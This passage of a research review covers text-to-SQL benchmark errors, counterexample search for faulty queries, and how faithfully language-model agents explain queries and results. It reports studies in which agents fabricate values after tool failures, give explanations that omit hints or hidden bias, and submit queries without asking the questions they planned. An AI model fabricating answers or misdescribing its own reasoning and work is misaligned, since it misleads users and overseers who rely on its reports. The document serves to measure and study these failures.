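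Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked 498 questions from BIRD's official Mini-Dev subset and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0, that had public reference queries. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first ran test queries on each database and reported suspected faults. Two of the four researchers independently checked every flagged question, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases and, for BIRD, added errors that an earlier audit had found.

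They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%). *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, another paper by the same four researchers, gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow, which would be four more questions. Both benchmarks had four kinds of errors, and some questions had more than one. The examples are from BIRD.

| Kind of error | BIRD | Spider | Example |
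|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not fit the wording | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them |
| Query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also covers school districts |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | A figure for grades 1 to 12 includes kindergarten |
| Ambiguous question or output | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" fits columns in two tables |

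The mistake in the schools example comes from BIRD's notes on the schema, which described the column that distinguishes schools from districts as "unuseful". An agent that trusted the notes would have made the same mistake.

An error in a question does not always change an agent's score. Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. On average, an agent's result changed from wrong to right on 16.4 of the 100 questions and from right to wrong on 8.0. About a quarter of the original results were therefore unreliable.

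The agent CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. On 12 of the questions where it gained credit, the researchers had corrected only the reference query, and CHESS had already been right on 11 of these. In five of the 12, the original reference query omitted the keyword `DISTINCT` and so counted some things more than once, much as the join with the contacts table counted Brook four times. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two questions because it made the same mistake as the annotators.

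The ranking also changed. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first, and the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The sample had only 100 questions, but before correction it ranked the systems much as the full development set did, with a correlation of 0.85. The choice of sample therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the change.

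Such an audit can also become outdated when the benchmark is corrected. Jin and colleagues used the August version of Spider 2.0's reference queries, which the maintainers updated on October 29, 2025. The 62.8% figure may therefore no longer hold, although older scores still depend on the old queries. Alrashed and colleagues also attribute more than two-thirds of the apparent failures they examined to wrong labels.

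Changing data can cause further false verdicts. If a benchmark stores "3" as the correct number of paying customers and Elm then joins, a correct query returns 4 and fails. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* recommends testing on fixed copies of the data because a score is hard to interpret when the data vary between runs.

### Searching for a database on which two queries differ

For six of the 100 questions, Jin and colleagues also changed the data, because a wrong query could return the same result as the corrected one. To answer one of these questions, a query must find the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them alphabetically puts a lap of 11 minutes before one of 2 minutes. No stored lap exposed this error, so the researchers added one of 11:00.365.

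SpotIt automates the search for such rows. It assumes that each table has a certain number of rows with unknown values, and translates both queries into formulas for what they would return. It then adds the condition that the results differ. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, either finds suitable values or shows that no database of this size separates the queries. For the queries with and without the active filter, one row is enough:

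```
The correct query keeps the row if:  account_type = 'paying' AND status = 'active'
The faulty query keeps the row if:   account_type = 'paying'
The results differ if:               only one of the queries keeps the row
```

Any solution is a paying customer whose status is not active, such as Elm. SpotIt begins with one row per table and goes up to five. When it finds a database, it runs both queries on it to confirm that the results differ.

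Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to the queries that ten systems wrote for 1,533 BIRD questions, checking only those that had passed BIRD's own test. When SpotIt found a difference, it usually did so within seconds. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system, a version of CSC-SQL, fell from 71.32% to 58.80% and dropped to third place.

SpotIt shows only that two queries differ, and the reference query may be the faulty one, so not all these queries can be counted as silent failures. In a random sample of 50 differences for CSC-SQL, the researchers found that the reference query was at fault in most cases, the system's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should exclude two codes for normal results, `-` and `+-`,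 but its condition reads `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the lone text after `OR` as false, so the query excludes only the first code. The reference query still returns the right date of birth on BIRD's data, and all ten systems wrote queries that differed from it.

On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test but failed SpotIt's. The reference query was faulty in 31 of these, and the question was ambiguous in three. The systems made real errors on only the other two.

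After the researchers also tried databases that SpotIt had found for the other systems, 207 of CSC-SQL's passing queries differed from the reference. If 26% of these were wrong, as in the sample, BIRD's test passed about 54 wrong queries by coincidence, or 3.5% of all questions. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is much lower than the fall in the score suggests. SpotIt also examines only queries that passed, so it can lower a score but cannot restore credit to a correct query that failed because of a faulty reference.

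Another objection is that some of the databases SpotIt finds could never occur in practice. SpotIt may fill an account-type column with strings of digits, or leave a value missing where the real data are always complete. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the search to realistic data, using rules that hold in the benchmark's database. These rules can limit a column to a range of numbers or a set of values, exclude missing values, or require that one column determine another or never exceed it.

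A rule can hold in the sample data by accident. A program that generalized from the four customers might conclude that every customer is active, and the search could then never produce Elm. Tremante and colleagues therefore ask a language model whether each rule is likely to hold beyond the sample. This check kept 1,916 of the 6,264 rules.

This step matters for a BIRD question about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The reference query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8000, while the system's query correctly excludes it. A rule that incomes start at 8110, the lowest value in the data, would hide this difference. The language model relaxed the rule, and the search found a plausible district with an income of 8000.

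The next table gives the accuracy and rank of the four systems that led on BIRD's own test. The scores in the middle column are slightly higher than those in the first SpotIt paper.

| System | BIRD's test | Search without the extra rules | Search with the checked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.32% (1st) | 60.10% (3rd) | 63.43% (2nd) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2nd) | 60.89% (1st) | 63.56% (1st) |
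| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3rd) | 56.91% (6th) | 60.56% (5th) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4th) | 60.50% (2nd) | 63.17% (3rd) |

Even with realistic data, the ten systems lose 6.1 to 8.8 points. The fairest column depends on how the data may change. For example, one query computes an average with `AVG`, which skips missing values, while the reference divides the total by the number of rows. The two agree as long as no value is missing, and Tremante and colleagues let the user decide whether to rely on that. Similarly, ParSEval, a tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues, lets developers compare queries under different assumptions, including whether duplicate rows count.

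### Questions the agent does not ask

A better reference query does not help if the question omits something only the user knows. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied questions with several such gaps, which they call ambiguities. For instance, a request to rank products may not name the criterion. The agent could explore the database and ask a simulated user questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 played both roles. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent could solve when given all the clarifications in advance. This filter separates failures to ask from failures to write SQL, but it also makes the scores incomparable with those on the leaderboard.

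On 171 tasks from BIRD-Interact, an interactive version of BIRD, accuracy rose from 22.8% without clarification to 74.3% when the agent could ask clarifying questions. The average task had 3.6 ambiguities, and the agent raised only 2.6 of them. Li and colleagues then compared this agent with one told to plan its questions in advance, and with their own system, PlanPool.

| Outcome | Free to ask | Told to plan | PlanPool |
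|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all ambiguities raised | 33.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Right, at least one not raised | 40.4% | 37.4% | 32.2% |
| Wrong, at least one not raised | 17.0% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Questions per task | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Li and colleagues use the term "silent failure" only for the third row. The second row is the larger group. In these tasks, the agent resolved at least one ambiguity without asking and still got the expected result, so execution accuracy counts them all as successes. In the remaining tasks, the agent raised every ambiguity but got the answer wrong.

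Telling the agent to ask more questions raised its accuracy, from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. But of the ten or so questions it asked, only 4.8 on average were about the ambiguities. Another 2.9 were about details that did not matter, and the user could not answer 1.8. When the researchers gave the agent all the information about the database at the start, it asked fewer questions and its accuracy fell to 69.6%.

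The agent planned 4.1 questions per task but asked only 3.3. It often wrote the query after a few answers, without having judged the remaining questions irrelevant, so a user who had read the plan would have been misled about what the agent checked. PlanPool keeps the planned questions in a separate list and prevents the agent from submitting a query until it has asked or explicitly dropped each one. The agent can also add questions, and it did so in 30.4% of tasks but dropped questions in only 4.7%.

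PlanPool does not always improve accuracy. On a second set of 225 tasks, it scored 67.1%, the same as the agent that was free to ask. An agent that reviewed its own query for unverified assumptions scored 70.7%, but in 36.9% of the tasks it gave a right answer and left at least one ambiguity unraised, compared with 19.1% for PlanPool. Choosing by execution accuracy would therefore favor the agent that relied more on its own assumptions.

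These figures do not measure whether explanations are faithful. Li and colleagues count an ambiguity as resolved only if the agent asked about it, so an agent that wrote "I used the calendar quarter" in its reply would get no credit, even though that sentence would help an analyst who meant the fiscal quarter. An agent could also ask about every ambiguity, write the right query and then describe it incorrectly.

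### Definitions that are not in the schema

Zhang cites an experiment by Rumiantsau and Fokeev as evidence that writing down a company's definitions helps. They used 100 questions about a public retail sales dataset with 25 tables. Three models each answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters.

An analyst who knew the data wrote the document. It gives formulas for measures such as gross margin, lists the table to use for each kind of question, and explains oddities in the data. The models had one attempt per question and could not look at the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the returned rows matched those of the reference query, allowing some harmless differences in form. The researchers excluded one question because its reference query needed too much memory.

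| Model | Schema only | With the document | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

These gains are too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the models could be. Most of the errors that disappeared were ones a better model could not have avoided by reading the schema more carefully. For example, one table records the stock of each product on each day, and models with only the schema often added up all the days, which gave figures about 1,000 times too high. The sales data end in 2009, but the models took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and got an empty result.

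For some questions, the correct answer is the one that follows the company's convention. In this dataset, "sales" on its own means online sales, and both the document and the reference queries follow this rule. A model that didn't have the document and also counted sales in shops was not misreading the question. Part of the gain therefore comes from models applying a rule they were given. This is useful to a company that has agreed on its rules, but it doesn't help when two departments use the same word differently.

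Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, a company that makes software for managing such definitions. The analyst who wrote the document knew the data but had not seen the final questions, and the researchers concede that a document written without any knowledge of the test might help less. The judge is from the same model family as two of the three models tested, although this should affect both conditions equally. In earlier work on BIRD, one sentence of background knowledge per question also raised GPT-4's accuracy, from 34.88% to 54.89%.

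It is less clear how the result applies to agents that look up definitions as they work. Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal experiment in which an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge did no better than models given only the schema, but they give no details. Even with the whole document in the prompt, the models got almost a third of the questions wrong, many of which involved calculations that the document did not define.

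### What a score implies about an explanation

Execution accuracy does not depend on the text around an answer. An agent that passes 75 of 100 questions could describe all 100 queries faithfully, including the 25 that failed, or describe all of them falsely. The agent's query without the filter for active customers passes whether the reply correctly describes it as covering "all paying customers" or wrongly describes it as covering "active paying customers".

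Almost every reply claims, at least implicitly, that its result answers the user's question, and a benchmark score is evidence about that claim. An accuracy of 75% suggests that the claim is false about a quarter of the time on similar questions. Zhang points out that this kind of correctness can be measured only against a named source of labels, and in BIRD that source is a set of reference queries with many errors. The estimate may therefore be too high or too low.

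The score also counts refusals and wrong answers alike as failures, although only a wrong answer can mislead an analyst who cannot read the query. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 benchmark by the software company dbt Labs that compared models writing ordinary SQL with models working through a fixed set of definitions. When the models using definitions failed, they typically replied that they could not answer, while the models writing SQL confidently gave wrong numbers.

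## Experiments comparing explanations with the query and the result

Researchers test a model's explanations separately from its answers. They either give the model a query and compare its description with the query, or give it a query result and compare its statement about the result with the rows.

### Describing Cypher queries

Pusch and colleagues tested five models on 90 Cypher queries about an invented film graph. The simplest query looks for the films in which a person named Alice acted. Others follow as many as three relationships, for instance from Alice to a film, then to a critic who has it as a favorite, then to the critic's city of birth. Some also filter by year of release.

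Only 15 of the queries are sound. The researchers planted a fault in each of the other 75, mostly of these kinds:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed relationship | A film acted in Alice |
| Nonsense relationship | Alice "likes to eat" a film |
| Nonsense node type | Alice acted in a food |
| Missing node type, misleading name | A variable called `celebrity` that could match any node |
| Senseless filter | Released after 2020 and before 2010 |

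Each model had to explain the query step by step, sum it up in one or two sentences, and point out anything wrong with it. The prompt mentioned reversed relationships and senseless names. One researcher judged all the outputs by hand and counted a summary as correct if it was accurate and complete.

| Model | Correct summaries | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 69 of 90 (77%) | 66 of 75 (88%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
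| DeepSeek Reasoner | 66 of 90 (73%) | 67 of 75 (89%) | 0 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 64 of 90 (71%) | 58 of 75 (77%) | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 60 of 90 (67%) | 51 of 75 (68%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 of 90 (52%) | 64 of 75 (85%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

Even the best model got almost a quarter of the summaries wrong, although the queries were short and the subject familiar. Claude did significantly worse on summaries than the top three models. The false alarms are harder to interpret because there were only 15 sound queries. The models' false-alarm rates did not differ significantly, and a model with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to about 20%.

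### Why a missing year matters

Leaving out a year accounts for more than four-fifths of DeepSeek Reasoner's incorrect summaries and more than half of those by o1-preview and o3-mini. When the researchers did not count a missing year as an error if it appeared in the step-by-step text, queries with more relationships or more complicated clauses were no longer significantly harder to summarize.

The year in a filter determines which records a query includes. Suppose the analyst asks for revenue per customer over the company's whole history, and the agent copies a query that still filters for last year. A summary that omitted the year would match her question and hide the mistake. She could find the mistake in the step-by-step text, but a short summary is meant to save people from reading the steps.

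Other omissions are less serious. Some of the queries label a film "old" if it came out before 2010 and "new" otherwise. A summary that leaves out the 2010 cutoff still describes the right films, but the reader has to guess what "old" means. The strict scoring rule treats this omission the same as a missing filter.

Pusch and colleagues suspect that the models tend toward brevity at the expense of faithfulness, and suggest training them to keep information about time. Their prompt may have contributed, since it called for a concise explanation without unnecessary details but didn't specify which details were unnecessary. A simple precaution, which they did not test, would be to list every filter value next to the summary. A program could copy the values from the query without using a language model.

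### Faults that show without the question

All five models detected the nonsense names and the contradictory filters. Only Claude detected more than half of the missing node types (79%). o1-preview and DeepSeek Reasoner detected every reversed relationship, but the other three missed some, even though the prompt mentioned this fault.

A model can flag a fault in a query and still describe the query incorrectly. All five models flagged the three queries with contradictory years, but Claude and o1-preview got all three summaries wrong. Claude also got the summary wrong for every query with a reversed relationship. It may have described the query's apparent purpose, such as finding Alice's films, even though the reversed pattern would match nothing in this graph. If so, withholding the user's question does not fully prevent a model from describing an intention, because it can infer one from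 the names in the query.

The fault-detection scores are weak evidence of how well models detect silent failures. Most of the planted faults make a query look odd on its own, but a query that averages revenue over all active customers looks sensible. Detecting the missing trial filter requires the analyst's question, which the models in this experiment were not given. They also weren't given the schema, so they had to infer the direction of a relationship from its name. This can cause false alarms, because two graphs may store the same relationship in opposite directions.

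The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Pusch and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 only on writing queries, not on explaining them.

### Explanations of SPARQL and SQL

*Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2025) studied software whose components fetch their input with SPARQL queries and store their output as triples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated explanations of the queries and the triples. Three experts compared these explanations with ones made from fixed templates and mostly preferred the models' text.

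Such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. The templates for the output copied their values from the triples, so Schiese and colleagues assumed the facts in them were correct. The experts still gave these templates an average of only 3.7 out of 5, so the score must also reflect how useful the text seemed. In a preliminary study, the researchers found that the models' explanations misused the data to varying degrees, so they added a separate score based on the individual facts.

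In *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated part of this comparison for SQL. They trained two small models to pair each step of an explanation with a fragment of SQL. For example, one question asks how many patients had "crnry athrscl natve vssl", an abbreviated diagnosis. One step of the explanation names the column that stores the diagnosis, and the SQL fragment paired with it contains the matching filter.

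Qiu and colleagues call an explanation consistent if every table, column, value, aggregation and join in the final query appears in some step, and everything declared in the steps appears in the query. A program can check both conditions. On MIMICSQL, a benchmark of 10,000 questions about hospital records, two models reached execution accuracies of 94.3% and 95.6%, and they report that the steps remained consistent with the queries. Training a small model to write the steps lowered its accuracy at first, but giving it matching values and columns from the database made up for the loss.

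This definition still allows some unfaithful descriptions. It does not mention comparison operators, so a step could cover only patients under 65 while the query also includes those aged exactly 65. The English text of a step could also misdescribe the fragment beside it.

An explanation can also become inaccurate after the model has finished. If a filter value is not in the database, a program replaces it with the most similar stored value, provided the similarity is at least 0.75. The program logs the change, but unless it also updates the explanation, the user still sees the original value there.

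An explanation can also be consistent with a wrong query. Without evidence from the database, one of the small models looked for the diagnosis in a table of procedures. A step that named this table would be consistent with the query but would not help count the patients. Qiu and colleagues therefore separately measure factuality, which is whether the database supports the explanation. They treat consistency and factuality as distinct from faithfulness, which is stricter.

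Some explanations also give the source of each part of a query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a note that `WHERE year = 2023` comes from the words "in 2023" in the question. A program can confirm that the note describes the filter correctly, but the query doesn't show whether those words led the model to write the filter.

### Trace integrity and execution contracts

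To decide when a correct answer has an invalid trace, Dutta and Moharir list seven properties that a sound trace must have:

| Property | What it requires | How it could fail for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace records the measure, filters, grouping and period | It records the answer but no period |
| Executable | It contains a query or plan that someone can run | It contains only prose |
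| Schema-valid | Every table and column exists | It names a customer region, but the schema has only an office region |
| Operator-faithful | The operations match the request | It totals the revenue instead of averaging it |
| Replayable | The same data give the same result again | Nobody recorded which version of the data the agent used |
| Answer-consistent | The reply follows from the result | The query returns South and the reply names North |
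| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the calculation and its assumptions | The system keeps only the final answer |

To make these properties easier to check, they propose an execution contract, a structured record that the agent makes before or alongside the query. Slightly simplified, the one for the analyst's original question looks like this:

```
tables:    customers, revenue
join:      customers.customer_id = revenue.customer_id
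filters:   status = 'active'
           account_type != 'trial'
           revenue.date in last_quarter
group by:  customers.region
measure:   SUM(revenue.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer_id)
```

A program can detect that a query with no trial filter breaks the contract. But the model also writes the contract, which can be wrong or vague. This contract, for example, repeats "last quarter" without defining it.

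Dutta and Moharir recommend that the model normally commit to its plan before it receives any values from the database. A model that already has the result could write a plausible account of a calculation it never planned. They did not test this recommendation.

One experiment tested whether it helps to write a plan first. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions from BIRD's Mini-Dev subset under three prompts, which asked for SQL directly, a short prose summary of the operations and then SQL, or a contract and then SQL. A program reduced each reference query to a list of its tables, joins, filters and other operations, then compared the model's query with that list.

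| Measure | Direct SQL | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query ran | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Answer correct | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Trace valid | 39% | 43% | 40% |
| Answer, plan and query consistent | 84% | 67% | 82% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 55.0% (11 of 20) | 59.1% (13 of 22) | 45.8% (11 of 24) |

The percentages in the last row are based on too few answers to rank the prompts. The 95% interval is 32% to 77% for direct SQL, 36% to 79% with a summary and 26% to 67% with a contract.

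These percentages also don't measure the share of answers that were right by luck. As Dutta and Moharir acknowledge, the program flags some valid rewrites because it cannot establish that they are equivalent to the reference query. The reference queries are another source of error, since Jin and colleagues found errors in more than half of the Mini-Dev questions they checked. The SpotIt experiments suggested that about 5% of one system's passing queries were wrong. That system was much stronger than the simple set-up here, but the gap between 5% and these percentages is so large that many of the invalid traces probably belong to correct queries.

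A valid trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With direct SQL, 39 traces passed, but only nine of them had results that matched the reference. Some of the other 30 may differ only in harmless ways, such as an extra column.

The consistency figures matter most for explanations. An answer counted as consistent only if it followed from the query that ran and from the summary or contract, if there was one. About 16 of the 83 queries that ran after a summary failed this test. Someone who read the summary as a description of the query would often have been misled.

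Direct SQL had an advantage because there was no summary for the query to contradict. The summaries did not make the answers noticeably worse. Queries could also have contradicted the contracts, yet the consistency figure was as high as the share of queries that ran. This suggests that a model follows a structured plan more closely than a prose one, although the experiment covers only one model, and Dutta and Moharir still found some mismatches between contracts and queries. A summary written before the query can only describe what is planned, so an agent should not show it to the user as an account of what it did.

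### Putting results into words

In *Can LLMs Narrate Tabular Data?*, Singh, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models put query results into words. They used the results of BIRD's reference queries, so any error in a statement came from the wording step. In the prompt, they told the models to use only what was in the table, calculate nothing and include every row.

Four models each wrote one statement for each of 165 questions, and people judged all 660 statements. A statement had to be complete, faithful and readable to be acceptable. The researchers measured the size of a result as the number of rows plus the number of columns.

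| Rows plus columns | Phind-CodeLlama 34B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 | 80% | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 to 49 | 60% | 77% | 83% | 62% |
| 50 to 499 | 52% | 57% | 59% | 30% |
| All | 65% | 75% | 78% | 63% |

The most common error was leaving out information. For a question about when a set of cards was released, the result had three dates, but Llama 3.1 70B gave only one. For another question, the result had ten card sets, and Llama 3.1 405B named one. Both replies look complete, so a user who cannot see the table has no reason to ask for more. Other errors included making up content, putting rows in the wrong order, and skipping missing values instead of reporting them as unavailable.

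The bottom row of the table makes the problem look more common than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers sampled all result sizes about equally, although large results are rare in BIRD. Weighting each size by its frequency in their dataset would raise GPT-4o's 63% to about 73%. They also left out single-value results, which make up 62% of the dataset and should be easy to state. Some of GPT-4o's failures on large results were due to messy formatting, not unfaithfulness.

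Singh and colleagues also developed Combo-Eval, a method for finding bad statements automatically. It first calculates the share of words in a reference text that also appear in the statement. It accepts the statement if the share is above 90% and rejects it if the share is very low. A language model judges the rest. The reference text can be a statement written by a person. When there is none, the method uses the user's question together with the result, and the threshold for acceptance is 87%.

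The next table shows the method's results with GPT-4o as the judge. The catch rate is the share of bad statements the method flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good statements it flagged.

| Reference text | Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human statement | GPT-4o alone | 66% | 7% |
| Human statement | Combo-Eval | 71% | 11% |
| Question and result | GPT-4o alone | 50% | 4% |
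| Question and result | Combo-Eval | 55% | 6% |

A deployed agent has no human statement for each new question, so the last two rows are the relevant ones. The judge accepted nearly half of the bad statements, even though it had the full result. Combo-Eval's main benefit is that it needs fewer calls to the judge, 24% fewer with the question and result as reference and 61% fewer with a human statement.

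Counting shared words is a reasonable way to find omissions but a poor way to find other errors. If the result is "Arden 100, Brook 300" and the statement swaps the two numbers, every word is still there, and Combo-Eval would accept the statement without consulting the judge. Invented sentences don't lower the share either, because it measures only how much of the reference text is in the statement.

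### Empty, partial and failed results

In those experiments, the model always received a complete and correct result, but agents sometimes don't. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for specific values, such as an account balance, and made it call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not having one. Under a prompt typical of deployed agents, 14.1% of the responses to 688 questions were dishonest by this definition.

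| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| An outdated or expired value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the required field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The model reported a failure correctly whenever the tool reported an error. The high fabrication rates for redacted and garbled values may overstate the harm, because a response that repeats the unusable text also counts as fabrication. A user will probably notice that a balance of "#Zx!!" is wrong, but a made-up dollar amount is much harder to spot.

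The rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when one sentence was added to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before answering. Sethi and colleagues think this helped because it gave the model a named alternative to answering.

The model still has to detect that something is wrong, which is difficult when a partial result looks complete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks with files, web requests and SQLite databases, and interfered with a tool call in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact. This rate averaged 38% when the tool returned only part of the data and 15% when it denied permission. When permission was denied, 78% of the runs ended with an honest report of failure or no answer.

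Sethi's model did well on truncated data and Kaynar's agents did badly, but the missing data was easier to notice in Sethi's test because the requested value was visibly absent. In Kaynar's test, an agent could receive half the rows of a table and calculate a total from them without any sign that the rest was missing. The 38% may be too low for cases like this, because truncation left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

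In another experiment, Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same call each time and varied only what it returned. The agents fabricated an answer in 35% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned an explicit refusal. The content of the response therefore affected how often the agents fabricated answers, separately from any effect of where in the task the failure occurred.

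An instruction never to fabricate values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. A program that checked answers against the tools' output did not help with partial data either, because the total was correct for the rows the agent had received. To catch this error, the program would need the expected number of rows, which Zhang's certified counts also depend on.

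When the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning, the rate of fabricated answers with partial data rose to 52%. Writing out the reasoning apparently helps an agent notice when a result is incomplete. The most capable of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4, still fabricated an answer in 27% of its runs with partial data.

### Results that answer a different question

An empty result can also mean that the data system did not interpret the request correctly. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this in commercial web services that agents use as tools. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level `vp` but no records and no error message for `vice_president`. When the company-size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range.

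The researchers ran twelve models on ordinary tasks with such services. The models detected the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they reported to the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. When the researchers listed the allowed values in the tool's machine-readable description, a fault that had occurred in all 88 attempts disappeared. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests, but the fix does not depend on that platform.

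The same can happen in SQL. If the agent filters the four customers with `account_type != 'free trial'`, the filter removes no one, because the stored value is `trial`. Dunn stays in the average and the query returns North. The description "excludes accounts marked 'free trial'" is faithful to the query, but the analyst will naturally take it to mean that the trial accounts are gone. It would help to add that the filter removed no rows.

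### Four kinds of error

The errors in these experiments can be sorted by how the text departs from the record:

| Kind of error | What the agent had | What the text claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Three school websites | There is one website |
| Invention | A garbled account balance | The balance is $4,182.30 |
| Wrong scope | The sum of half the rows, 32,000 | This is the total revenue "across all rows", which was really 48,750 |
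| Unsupported causal wording | A working tool that returned a garbled balance | The balance is missing because the agent cannot access account balances |

The first example is from Singh and colleagues and the third is from Kaynar and colleagues. Sethi and colleagues wrote the other two as illustrations, but they also observed both kinds of error. False reasons were rare, appearing in about 12 of the 688 responses to a neutral prompt and in only one response to the prompt typical of deployed agents.

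A related error is reading a meaning into the data that the result doesn't support. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote that a client was "doing well with payments, as indicated by the status 'A'". Nothing in the result explained what "A" meant. The guess may have been right, but GPT-4o presented it as something the data showed.

A checker can find omissions by looking in the text for each item from the query or the rows, but to find inventions it has to check each claim in the text against the record. Checking in only one direction will miss the other kind of error. For example, a check for omissions alone would miss the swapped and invented content in the Combo-Eval example. To find a wrong scope, the checker also needs a record of what the system left out.

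Checking a causal claim often requires a further query. Suppose the agent correctly reports that South has the highest average and adds that this is because the biggest customers are there. The row "South, 250" neither supports nor contradicts that reason. A query for the customer with the highest revenue returns Brook, who is in North.

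## Experiments on whether the model's stated reasons produced its answer

Another query can test a causal claim about the data, but not a claim about the model's reasons. If an agent says it left out the filter for active customers because every customer in the table is active, nothing in the database shows whether that was its reason. Researchers therefore test self-explanations by intervening on the model's input. They change one thing, such as a fact, a cell or a hint, and run the model again to see whether the output changes. They then check whether the result matches what the explanation named as important.

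To test the agent's stated reason for leaving out the filter, one could set Brook's status to inactive. If the agent still leaves it out, the stated reason is doubtful. One could also delete the old query from the prompt. If the agent then adds the filter, the old query influenced it, and the explanation should have mentioned this.

| | Changing the factor changes the output | Changing it makes no difference |
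|---|---|---|
| The explanation names the factor | Consistent with a faithful explanation | The explanation cites something that had no effect |
| The explanation doesn't name it | The explanation omits an influence | Consistent with a faithful explanation |

A model's output can vary from run to run, so a proper test compares many runs before and after the change. Even then, changing a factor that matters can have no effect. If the old query and the `status` column were each enough to make the agent drop the filter, changing either one alone would leave the output the same, and both would look irrelevant.

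### Hints and edited reasoning

Turpin and colleagues (2023) designed tasks to bias models' answers and found that the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In a similar example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never gender.

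Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. According to *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), the final answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it cannot have depended much on the text.

Newer reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before answering, do better, but their explanations still leave things out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles. An old query in an agent's prompt is usually a helpful hint, so if the same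 pattern holds there, the agent would seldom mention it.

Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. In one example, the standards a model applied varied systematically with the order of the locations in the question, but its reasoning never mentioned the order.

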